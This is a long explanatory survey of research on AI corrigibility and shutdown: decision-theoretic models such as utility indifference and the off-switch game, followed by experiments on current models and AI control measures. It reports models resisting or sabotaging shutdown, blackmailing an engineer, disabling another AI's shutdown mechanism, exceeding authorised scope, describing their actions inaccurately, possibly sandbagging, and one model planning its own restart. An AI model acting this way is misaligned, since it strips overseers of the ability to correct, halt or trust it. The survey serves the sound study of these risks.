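- tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps;
- does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage;
- preserves their ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

Corrigibility requires much more than Wiener asked of his self-driving car. A corrigible car would have to show its passenger the tree, repair its handle if it broke, and put a handle in any car it built.

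Soares and colleagues think it is a mistake to seek this behaviour by deducting points for deception or for blocking the button. They argue that the machine would still have its original reason to resist, so the penalty would only encourage it to look for a method that the penalty's wording does not cover. They compare this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. The comparison is a little unfair, since engineers often put guards on machines that would otherwise be dangerous, but a capable machine, unlike a circular saw, might search for gaps in its guard.

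"Corrigibility" (2015) studies a simple case with a single shutdown button. The machine should shut down when someone presses the button, have no reason to prevent or cause a press, build only machines that also obey the button, and otherwise do its normal work.

Even the first three of these requirements are surprisingly hard to meet together. Suppose the machine earns 10 points for its normal work and 2 for shutting down on request, and there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will press the button. Its expected score is 6. If it diverts some effort to deceiving its programmers, so that its work earns only 9 points but the chance of a press falls to 10 per cent, its expected score rises to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3.

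Raising the reward for shutdown to 20 points creates the opposite problem. The machine expects 15 points if it behaves normally and 18.9 if it spends the same effort on making a button press 90 per cent likely. It might even do harm deliberately so that someone switches it off. If the reward is 10 points, exactly what the machine's work is worth, neither preventing a press nor causing one is worth the effort.

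### Paying the machine to be indifferent

Utility indifference is based on that balance. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person guarding an AI system with a finger on a detonator. Normally the system would have to seize the detonator before misbehaving. If it valued being blown up as highly as success, it would have no reason to seize the detonator, and the guard could still stop it.

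The value of a machine's work changes over time, so a fixed payment will not do. Soares and colleagues write the adjustable version like this:

U = U_N, if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a), if someone presses it

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

Here U_N is the score for the machine's normal work, U_S is the score for how well it shuts down, *a* is whatever it does before anyone decides about the button, and E is the machine's expected value. *f* adds the score the machine would have expected if it had kept running and subtracts the score it expects from shutting down. If normal work is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 2, *f* is 8 and the machine expects 10 either way. If it wins a lottery and its work becomes worth 1,000, *f* rises to 998.

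The chance of a press then no longer affects the calculation. Soares and colleagues prove that this machine shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it will not accept even the smallest loss just to make a press more or less likely. But they also found two serious failures.

The first concerns machines that it builds. Suppose it is writing software for the heavy machinery on a building site. The project is worth 100 points without a stop function and 99 with one, because writing the function takes time. If someone presses the button and the machinery keeps going, U_S gives −1,000; if everything stops, it gives 0. This penalty would otherwise favor including the stop function, but *f* cancels it. A press is worth −1,000 + (100 + 1,000) = 100 without the stop function and 0 + 99 = 99 with it, so the machine leaves the function out to gain one point.

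The other failure comes from the words "no press" in the formula, because the machine plans as if nobody will press the button. Suppose it earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5 points. But the machine could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The only cases without a press are then the ones with heads, so the formula values building the arm at 10 points. The arm removes the bad results from the average without changing how the coin lands. A machine that could not reach its own button might threaten or do damage after bad news so that people would press it.

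Jessica Taylor proposed a fix in 2016. The machine considers one world in which someone presses the button and another in which nobody does, and it takes both as given, whatever it does beforehand. It then gains nothing by building the arm, because the arm doesn't change the chance that the coin lands tails in the world where nobody presses the button. According to *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), such a machine also has a reason to keep its subsystems stoppable, but none to keep the person properly informed.

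This still leaves open what "shutting down" means. Stopping a construction crane immediately may endanger the people beneath it, but lowering its load and clearing the site could take days, and part of the system has to stay on during that time.

### Learners that ignore interruptions

In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied how machines that learn by trial and error may learn the wrong lesson from being stopped. For example, a warehouse robot earns 6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 10 for fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and a worker then switches the robot off and carries it back in to keep it dry, so the trip earns nothing. Going outside now averages 5 points, so the robot learns to stay indoors, which the worker did not intend.

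Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. In a method called Sarsa, the value of a step depends partly on the action that actually came next, even if somebody forced it on the robot. The rainy trips therefore count, and the value of going outside comes to 5. In Q-learning, another common method, the value of a step depends on the best action available next. Once the robot is outside, the best action is fetching boxes, so going outside keeps its value of 10 however often the worker intervenes. Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning is already "safely interruptible" in this sense and that a small change gives Sarsa the same property.

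Their result assumes that interruptions leave the machine enough uninterrupted experience to learn its task. It also covers only what the machine learns from interruptions. Carey and Everitt classify the method as a form of utility indifference for machines that make many decisions. The method shares that approach's main weakness, since a robot that plans as if nobody will stop it has no reason to keep its button working.

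### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead model a robot whose only goal is to do what a person wants. The robot does not know exactly what that is, so the person's decision to switch it off is useful evidence.

The robot is considering an action worth U to the person. The person knows U, but the robot can only estimate it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the action and letting the person decide whether to switch it off. Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U over everything the robot thinks possible, and switching itself off is worth 0. A perfectly rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, deferring is never worse than acting at once or switching off.

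For instance, let U be +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3:

- acting: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4
- deferring: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The robot gains 3 points by leaving the switch alone, because the person stops it in the 30 per cent of cases where it would have done harm.

Real people make mistakes, which makes deferring to them less valuable. If the person decides wrongly at a rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 10 × *e* = 7 − 10*e*. At an error rate of 10 per cent, deferring is worth 6. At 30 per cent it is worth 4, the same as acting, and above 30 per cent the robot does better by acting without deferring.

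In this example, the robot should defer only if the person is wrong less often than the robot's own proposal would be. A robot that is 99 per cent sure of its action will defer only to someone who errs less than 1 per cent of the time. A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by deferring to a perfect overseer, and expects to do worse by deferring to one who makes mistakes.

A person who approves everything gives the robot no reason to bypass them, because deferring is worth exactly as much as acting, but their oversight is useless. A person who stops good actions does give it a reason to bypass them. In Anthropic's test, testers refused only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands. If the overseer in the example refused harmful actions at that rate, the robot would gain about 0.4 points by deferring, and the gain would disappear if the overseer also stopped more than 6 per cent of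 its good actions.

The argument thus assumes a reasonably rational person and an uncertain robot. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person is not fully rational, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that a very uncertain robot, despite having a strong reason to defer, is too inefficient to be useful. For example, most people would soon stop using an assistant that asked them about every email.

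### A machine that is wrong about what people want

The robot's uncertainty protects people only if the robot is uncertain about the right things. Soares and colleagues imagine a machine that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction and is unsure what produces it. It might listen to people to learn whether they prefer opiates or stimulants, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

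*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a numerical example of this objection. A machine can take a safe action worth 1 point or a risky one worth 2 points in good conditions and −50 in bad ones. Good and bad conditions are equally likely, and only the person knows which hold. There is also a 10 per cent chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the machine's model of human values, so that it scores the risky action in bad conditions as +54 instead of −50.

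A faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the person tells it about conditions, because it scores that action at 2 points in good conditions and 54 in bad ones, which beats the safe action either way. The fault and the bad conditions coincide in 5 per cent of cases, which take 2.5 points off the overall average. Even if everything else goes well, that average is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 2.5 = −1.05, so people whose button the machine can choose to ignore would do better without the machine.

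The average becomes positive if programmers hard-code the machine to obey the button without weighing the order against its goals. The person can then ask for the safe action and press the button if the machine does anything else, which gives an average of 0.9 points. But the loss returns if the machine can reach the risky action by a route on which the button does not work. Rewarding the machine for shutting down, as in utility indifference, keeps it off that route if the detour slightly reduces its total reward. The machine will take the route if the detour slightly increases that reward, for example because it can put the button's parts to another use.

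These are small, invented examples, and Carey does not estimate how likely such errors are. But people most need a shutdown button when something goes wrong that the designers did not foresee, and the off-switch game's guarantee holds only if the machine's understanding of human values is sound. Carey therefore prefers a safeguard that depends on one small, verified piece of code. This is good advice, although the code alone cannot stop a machine from finding a way around it.

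### What the person cannot see

The original game also assumes that the person knows what the action is worth. Garber and colleagues dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), in which the person and the machine each see only part of the situation. They found that a machine may then avoid shutdown even though it shares the goals of a perfectly rational person.

Suppose a robot proposes to delete a folder. From what the person can see, deleting it has a 30 per cent chance of being worth +10 and a 70 per cent chance of being worth −10, so they will refuse if asked. The robot has read the files and knows which value is correct, but cannot explain this to the person. If it always asks, the person always refuses and the result is 0. If it deletes the folder without asking, but only when it knows that deletion is worth +10, the average result is 3. The person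 does better on average when this robot bypasses them, but they cannot tell it from one that has misread the files.

Garber and colleagues show that giving either the human or the machine more information can make the machine defer to the human more or less often. The information makes new joint strategies possible, and the best of these may call for a different amount of deference. Designers may therefore have to accept somewhat worse results in exchange for a machine that reliably defers.

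Aran Nayebi's 2025 paper *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* makes that trade explicit. It gives the machine separate scores for deferring to people, keeping the switch accessible, telling the truth, having little impact and doing its task. The scores have a strict order of priority, so no amount of success at the task can outweigh a failure to defer. Nayebi proves that such a machine is corrigible in a single round of the game with hidden information. Nayebi also proves a limit on the chance of a violation over many steps, but the limit holds only if the machine has learned each score with a small error, which rules out a reversed sign like Carey's. A further proof shows that no general method can determine whether a machine altered by an attacker will ever stop being corrigible.

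*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to long tasks. At each step the machine chooses whether to act or ask, while the person chooses whether to trust it or check. Overman and Bayati prove that when the machine gains by acting more independently, the person is no worse off. The proof assumes that asking is a burden for the machine, and that whenever either side gains by changing its own behaviour, a quantity they share also rises. Much of the alignment is therefore assumed, which the paper partly acknowledges by treating the assumptions as specifications for designers to meet. The person also cannot override a machine that chooses not to ask.

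### A guarantee that depends on the person

Carey and Everitt set out what a machine would have to do to guarantee that people are no worse off for having it. Their example is a chatbot that tries to keep its user talking for as long as possible. They require three things, which together they call shutdown instructability:

- **Obedience:** the machine shuts down whenever the person asks, along with any systems it has created.
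- **Vigilance:** the machine's behaviour leaves the person willing and able to ask whenever shutting down would be better than continuing.
- **Caution:** shutting down does no harm on average.

Without the last of these, a machine could make itself indispensable. If it ran a hospital's power supply in a way that made the machine unsafe to turn off, even an attentive person would have no reason to ask for a shutdown.

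The guarantee holds because a vigilant person asks the machine to shut down whenever that would be better, and the machine obeys. If the person does not ask, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. The average result is therefore no worse than shutting down, which by the third requirement does no harm.

A machine might also shut down at the right times without obeying anyone. In one example, a chatbot manipulates its user's answer, works out what the user really wants, and then does the opposite of what the user said. It always stops when it should, but it will fail a user who comes to value being obeyed for its own sake. An obedient machine with a vigilant user still serves people who change their minds.

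Carey and Everitt offer a method that always produces an instructable machine if one is possible, but it requires knowing what is truly good for the person. As they point out, designers who knew that could build a machine to pursue it and would have much less use for the person's instructions. The two researchers suggest approximations, such as training machines to explain the consequences of their plans and to prefer actions with small or reversible effects.

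The guarantee also requires the overseer to be vigilant without fail. Mackworth's volunteers could not manage this when watching a pointer on a dial, and users who approve almost every command from an AI agent are further from it. A person can ask for shutdown more often than necessary and still count as vigilant, so very nervous supervision would satisfy the definition, but the machine would do little work. Because the guarantee depends on both the machine and its overseer, an engineer cannot provide it alone.

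### Is a useful machine bound to interfere?

Thornley asks which kinds of preference would make a machine interfere with its shutdown button. The machine can leave the button alone, or make a press less or more likely. His First Theorem shows that a machine that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. Even a slight preference is enough, because the machine gives up nothing by interfering in this setup.

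The theorem assumes that the machine's ranking of two prospects does not depend on which other prospects are available, and that if it ranks A above B and B above C, it also ranks A above C. The machine must prefer a higher chance of the better result, plan at least one step ahead, and be indifferent to shifts in probability between results it ranks equally. It must also judge tampering only by what it leads to.

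The Second Theorem suggests that useful machines will often have preferences about the button. Suppose a machine looks for facts, can find between 0 and 5 of them in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer when runs are the same length. There are then 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the machine ranks five facts in a short run equal to three in a long run, it must prefer four in a long run to either. It can therefore rank at most six of the pairs equal and will have a preference in the other 30 or more. The theorem further assumes completeness, meaning that the machine can compare any two prospects and ranks them equal if it prefers neither.

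The Third Theorem describes a tradeoff between making a machine patient and keeping it from resisting shutdown. A patient machine gives up something now for a larger gain later, such as 50 facts today for 101 tomorrow. In many cases, the same patience will lead it to give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from getting the 101. Machines that are too impatient to do this are also less useful.

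Thorstad accepts the First Theorem for the sake of argument but doubts that it describes the situations people fear most. His dog would rather eat what it has found on a walk, yet drops it when told to. Similarly, a machine may generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once someone asks. An urgent request is evidence that continuing would be disastrous, and a machine that cares about people's wishes has a reason not to defy them. He thinks a machine can be far from perfectly aligned and still heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

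This shows that catastrophe does not follow from the theorem alone. But the reply holds only if the machine interprets the request correctly and gives enough weight to the person's wishes, and Carey's faulty machine does not. Thornley also doubts designers could confirm that training had produced a general dislike of tampering. A machine that has learned not to block the button might still hide its behaviour, argue people out of pressing it, or build a decoy.

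Giving up completeness may avoid this problem. Many people have no preference between two very different careers, and a small bonus for one would not make them prefer it, as it would if they ranked the two exactly equal. A machine could lack a preference between short and long runs in the same way, while still preferring more facts to fewer when runs are equally long. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also recommends incomplete preferences of this kind, and treats the shutdown problem as a special case of the game in which a machine assists a person.

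Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents this way in 2026. The agents collect coins on a small grid and can press a button that makes the game longer. They learned to choose between short and long games almost at random and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in either.

Thorstad objects to the loss of performance. If a short game offers one coin and a long game 100, an ordinary agent collects 100, while the neutral one averages about 50. The loss has no upper limit, because the long game could offer any number of coins. It matters for any machine that has good reasons to keep going, such as a cleaning robot that could recharge and finish the floor. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely the machine is to resist shutdown without this training, which theorems cannot establish.

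### How this relates to Wiener

Wiener's argument implied two remedies: keeping the machine interruptible, or getting its purpose right before starting it. Corrigibility is an attempt to keep machines interruptible when they might interfere with the interruption. Soares and colleagues want it to work even if the purpose is wrong, so that a mistake in the purpose does not also stop people from interrupting the machine.

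In the off-switch game, the robot does not know its purpose exactly, so it has a reason to let people interrupt it. An interruption can tell it that it was about to do the wrong thing. This is close to Wiener's hope for feedback that "goes through us". Carey's examples show that if the robot's beliefs about human values are badly wrong, people also lose the ability to interrupt it. Designers no longer have to state the purpose perfectly, but they must correctly describe how the machine should learn it.

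The theory gives much less attention to time, which was Wiener's main worry. In the off-switch game the robot waits for as long as the person needs, but the driver in Wiener's 1960 example did not have that much time. If the person has so little time that they can only guess, their error rate is 50 per cent. In the off-switch example, deferring is then worth 2 points and acting is worth 4, so a robot that understood the situation would bypass the person.

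One branch of this research has direct evidence of Wiener's influence. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the 2016 paper in which Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues introduced the game of assisting a person, opens by quoting Wiener's warning about the purpose put into the machine. The same group introduced the off-switch game later that year. They found a statement of the problem in Wiener, but their solution, a machine uncertain about its own purpose, does not appear in his work.

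Utility indifference and corrigibility resemble Wiener's ideas, but neither Armstrong nor Soares and colleagues mention him. Soares and colleagues credit the argument about self-preservation to Omohundro, while Armstrong cites the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, among others, for the point that a detonator would not by itself keep an AI system from misbehaving. They may have known Wiener's work, but they did not need it to think of a shutdown button, since turning a machine off is the first thing most people would try if it had the wrong goal.

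## Do today's AI systems accept correction?

Researchers can work out in theory when a machine would have a reason to avoid shutdown, but they need experiments to find out whether real systems do so. The best-known experiments come from Palisade Research, an American non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. When researchers write that a model "resists" shutdown, they mean only that it did something to keep the shutdown from taking effect.

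### Palisade's experiments

Palisade gave each model a computer and a series of simple maths problems to request one at a time. Partway through, the model received a notice that requesting the next problem would shut the computer down. Palisade had instructed it, "If that happens, please allow yourself to be shut down."

In the first round, in May 2025, Palisade ran the test 100 times on each model. According to TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts*, three OpenAI models interfered with the shutdown: codex-mini in 12 runs, o3 in seven and o4-mini in one. Models from Anthropic, Google and xAI allowed it every time. When Palisade removed the sentence about allowing the shutdown, o3 interfered in 79 runs.

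Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues at Palisade then extended the work to 13 models and more than 100,000 runs. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) interfered with shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs when they had no instruction to allow it. Telling them to comply cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still interfered in 67 per cent of runs when Palisade added that it should comply even if it had not finished its task. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when Palisade told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

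The position of the shutdown instruction also mattered. Developers can put standing rules in a system prompt, which the model should give more weight than a user's message. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on halting AI agents, points out that moving the instruction there made most models more likely to resist shutdown. News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies* puts Grok 4's rate of resistance at 97 per cent when the instruction was in the system prompt. This is the most worrying of Palisade's results for ordinary users, because a company that deploys an agent would naturally put its shutdown rule there.

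### Were the instructions unclear?

Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models did not know which instruction came first, since Palisade had told them both to solve the problems and to let themselves be shut down. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, describe how the team built its own version of the task and varied the wording. They used a stricter measure than Palisade. A model complied only if it asked for the next problem immediately, so one that first tried to save its answers had failed. They ran each version 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro:

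| What the team told the model | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

The clearer wording also stopped all resistance from o3 and o4-mini in tests of 500 runs. When Gemini failed to comply, its written reasoning usually mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. It also often included speculation that the shutdown notice was the real puzzle. One of the researchers compared Gemini's position to that of someone in an escape room who is told that taking the key will end the game early and assumes the announcement is part of the game.

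A reader of the DeepMind post objected that the original wording was hardly ambiguous. If a teacher tells pupils before a maths quiz that someone may come to take their pens and that they should let him, the reader argued, few will hide their pens. Palisade also thought unclear instructions "can't be the whole explanation", as quoted in Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. The DeepMind team tried Palisade's clarified wording and found it worked less well than their own.

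DeepMind's test is strong evidence that confusion over priorities caused most of the behaviour in the models it covered. It did not include Grok 4, the model that Palisade found hardest to instruct. A perfect score over 1,000 runs also does not rule out a small failure rate. A model with a 0.3 per cent chance of ignoring each stop request would still have about a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

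This explanation does not make the behaviour harmless. Rajamanoharan and Nanda call it an accident risk because people who instruct an agent cannot foresee every conflict it will meet, a difficulty the owner of Wiener's bottle factory also had.

### Survival or the task?

The last two rows of the table suggest that the models were trying to finish their work. They accepted shutdown once the work was done, and the prospect of being wiped made no difference. But Palisade saw more resistance when it told models they would never run again, according to TRT World's *Advanced AI models show "survival-like" behaviours, researchers warn*. The two findings may be compatible, because an instruction strong enough to produce full compliance could hide a weak preference for staying on. The DeepMind team accepts that a mild preference may exist.

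The results of Anthropic's experiments with a fictional company are harder to explain by the task alone. Its model Claude Opus 4 read emails showing that an engineer planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. News Ghana reports that the model threatened to reveal the affair in about 84 per cent of runs. Anthropic later removed any explicit goal and described the replacement as having the same aims, but most of the models it tested still resorted to blackmail. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical. Others expressed doubt about the description of the new model, or wrote that losing them would be bad for the company. Anthropic could not determine how much a desire to survive, bad reasoning and suspicion of the set-up each contributed.

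Researchers in Berkeley and Santa Cruz found that models also protect each other. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled another AI's shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials if the two had worked well together. A Google DeepMind team had found that sabotage in tests of this kind almost disappeared when the prompts stopped stressing the importance of the goal. But Dawn Song, who worked on the Berkeley and Santa Cruz study, told Fortune that her prompts did not do this.

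In the discussion under the DeepMind post, one of the researchers argued that the motive matters because, if a model takes its goals from its instructions, people can put limits there too, which makes the worst dangers manageable. He was much more worried about a model with lasting goals of its own. His opponent replied that even a model with no lasting wish to survive could conclude in each new task that staying on is useful. The opponent expected longer and harder training tasks to strengthen this reasoning, and doubted that anyone could forbid every harmful shortcut in advance. The researcher's view fits the 2025 experiments better, but his remedy depends on models giving the limits more weight than the task, and in Palisade's tests Grok 4 often put the task first.

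### Newer models

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested models much closer to today's and used ordinary work instead of a puzzle. They took recordings of AI agents writing software, inserted a request to stop, and observed what the model did next. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its operator. They ran 63,000 tests, covering seven models, 150 tasks, six versions of the request, and ten points in each task where the request could appear.

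The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on one set of standard coding tasks (SWE-bench Verified), 3.6 per cent on another (Terminal-Bench 2), and 1.4 per cent on real developers' sessions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3 per cent on any of the three. These rates are far below Palisade's, but they do not show that models have improved, because in the new test the models had clear instructions on how to stop and no shutdown mechanism to tamper with.

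Obeying every stop request would be a fault of its own. An agent reads files and web pages that strangers may have written, and if it obeyed a command to stop that it found there, anyone could halt it. Biyani and colleagues therefore also planted false requests in the data. These are some of the results on Terminal-Bench 2:

| Model | Ignored a genuine request, with signature check | Ignored a genuine request, no check | Obeyed a planted request, no check |
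|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |

Without a way to check who was asking, models that ignored fewer genuine requests tended to obey more false ones. Fable 5's rate fell from 23 per cent to zero when it could check for a signature. The signature may not account for the whole drop, because it came with instructions that named the operator and listed stopping as one of the model's options. An operator could still easily adopt the signature and instructions together.

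In the tests without a check, 77 per cent of the failures were silent, meaning the model kept working instead of stopping or refusing. A supervisor who watched only for refusals would have missed them.

Some models also continued after confirming that the request was genuine, which accounted for 61 per cent of the failures in the developers' sessions. The most common stated reason in those sessions was that the task came first. The Chinese model Kimi K3, ordered to stop because it had used 95 per cent of its budget, treated the order as a deadline and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." Such remarks suggest that the models continued in order to finish the task rather than to preserve themselves, although a model's stated reason may not be what caused its behaviour.

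Biyani and colleagues also checked whether their tests were recognisable as tests, because a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual. Two other AI models estimated how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation, on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard coding tasks scored about 0.95 or higher. The developers' sessions scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use. Four of the seven models tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, never failed in the developers' sessions. This is the best available evidence that leading models stop when told to, though a model under test may notice clues that the two models scoring the transcripts missed.

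The method cannot detect a model that prevents the request from being made, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to press the button would get a perfect score.

### What developers ask of their models

Developers train models to accept correction in much the same way as they train them to be polite or accurate. They describe the behaviour they want, produce examples of it, and reward the model for responses that people or other models rate highly. Anthropic calls its description a constitution and published a new version in January 2026. Claude uses it to generate many of the training examples and to rank possible responses.

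In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to give very high priority to what it calls broad safety, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight and correction of AI during the present period. When they conflict, broad safety generally comes before Claude's other ethical values and helpfulness. Anthropic's reason is that training is unreliable, so a version of Claude could have harmful values without knowing it, and people cannot yet verify an AI system's values well enough to let it decide when to resist. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to accept correction even when resisting would be right, and admits that this has a downside. Carey preferred a hard-coded safeguard for the same reason.

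An AI system can accept correction without agreeing with it or obeying every order. Under Anthropic's rules, Claude may argue, propose something else, or refuse to take part as a "conscientious objector". It must not deceive the people in charge, sabotage the work, secretly do it badly, copy itself elsewhere, or resist retraining and shutdown. For example, if a researcher asks for training data that Claude believes will make another model cruel, Claude may decline and explain why, but it must not accept the job and slip in errors. Refusals can also be unsafe if Claude uses them as leverage to gain wider influence. If someone stole the model, or Anthropic engaged in extreme misconduct, Claude should stop helping but still not fight a shutdown.

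The distinction between open refusal and sabotage is useful because open refusal leaves people informed and able to act, while sabotage prevents both. The distinction is less clear in practice, because an agent that openly refuses to stop has still defeated the correction, even though it has deceived no one. The right to object therefore cannot include refusing to be shut down.

OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, relies more on a chain of command, in which OpenAI's own rules come before a developer's instructions, and the developer's before the user's. It also forbids a model to pursue goals beyond those its instructions imply, such as self-preservation or evading shutdown. It says an agent should work within an agreed scope and ask before going beyond it. Anthropic tries harder to persuade the model, hoping that a model that understands the reasons will apply them in situations nobody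 described. OpenAI's ranking is easier to test, because an inspector can check which instruction the model followed. Palisade's result is a problem for any such ranking, because models followed the instruction less when it was moved up to the system prompt.

### Astra and its authorised scope

Staying within an authorised scope is a form of accepting correction in advance. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* described the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at respecting security boundaries and its authorised scope. The evidence included a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI staff's use of Codex, the company's coding agent.

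The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the opposite in simulated cybersecurity work. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs it reasoned that an action was outside its scope and went ahead anyway. AISI tested the model without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. Both findings could be correct, because everyday coding seldom gives a model a reason to attack anything. Its average conduct can therefore improve while its conduct in rarer, more dangerous work gets worse.

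On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model went beyond its tasks without checking back, sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor.

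The same model had become better at finishing difficult work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI had reduced what it calls "model laziness", or giving up too early, and that Jain described the balance between persistence and scope as difficult. Suppose an agent repairing a website finds that it lacks the password to a database. A persistent agent looks for another way in, while one that respects its scope asks the owner. Training that rewards an agent for getting past obstacles may also teach it to get around prohibitions.

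OpenAI deserves credit for finding the problem and withholding the model. But the case also shows that acceptance of limits can weaken from one version to the next, so developers have to test every version for it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

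### Good behaviour in a test

A capable model could pass a safety test by hiding what it can do or would do. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. OpenAI admitted that if GPT-6 Astra sandbagged covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it", according to the newsletter Transformer. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that the model was already doing so on safety tasks it disliked, though he offered this as a suspicion, not a finding. *GPT-6 Astra*, a critical review on the website LessWrong, argues that some of the model's apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign.

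Artificial scenarios can also exaggerate the danger. Palisade's shutdown notice arrived in the middle of trivial maths problems, and Anthropic's scenario made its fictional engineer very easy to blackmail. *The Law of Stop* cites a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations in which models resisted shutdown about 16 per cent of the time, well below the rates in engineered dilemmas. That rate would still be far too high for an agent in charge of anything important.

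Unstaged incidents avoid both problems, but few are on record. OpenAI disclosed one in October 2026, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 described it in *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026). An internal model assisting a researcher read in a workplace chat that a system update would shut it down. It considered arranging its own restart from outside but dropped the idea. It then left notes for whoever took over, warned the researcher about the interruption, and asked for a missing access key, which it used to move itself to the new environment.

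Williams did not count this as misalignment, but said that a model that plans for its own shutdown could make other failures more serious. Most of its actions were ones a conscientious assistant would take before an office move. The request for a key gave the researcher a chance to say no, but the restart would have left the researcher out of the decision.

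## How do developers keep control of AI systems they cannot fully trust?

Developers who are not sure a model will accept correction can still limit what it can do. Researchers call this AI control, meaning safety measures that should hold even if the system's aims are wrong. Alignment is the attempt to get the aims right. Developers can combine the two, much as a shop owner hires cashiers she believes are honest and still counts the till every evening.

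Suppose a company uses an AI agent to tidy up its customer records. The company can limit the agent's access by giving it a copy of the records and no internet connection. It can monitor the commands the agent runs and have a person review selected ones, such as any command that deletes more than 100 records. It can also halt the agent by revoking its password or stopping the program. These measures would work as well on a badly aligned agent as on a well-aligned one, provided the agent cannot get around them.

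OpenAI still relies mainly on alignment. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra calls alignment "the primary lever" against misbehaviour, with monitoring as an additional layer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out safeguards for each stage of a model's development and release. During research, staff contain models in sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments. Once employees start using a model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors it closely. When the public gets access, OpenAI also guards against misuse.

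Several layers of protection are safer than one only if they fail for different reasons. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, because someone had left an outside tester's environment connected to the internet. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company acknowledged that it had largely relied on one layer, the configuration of that environment.

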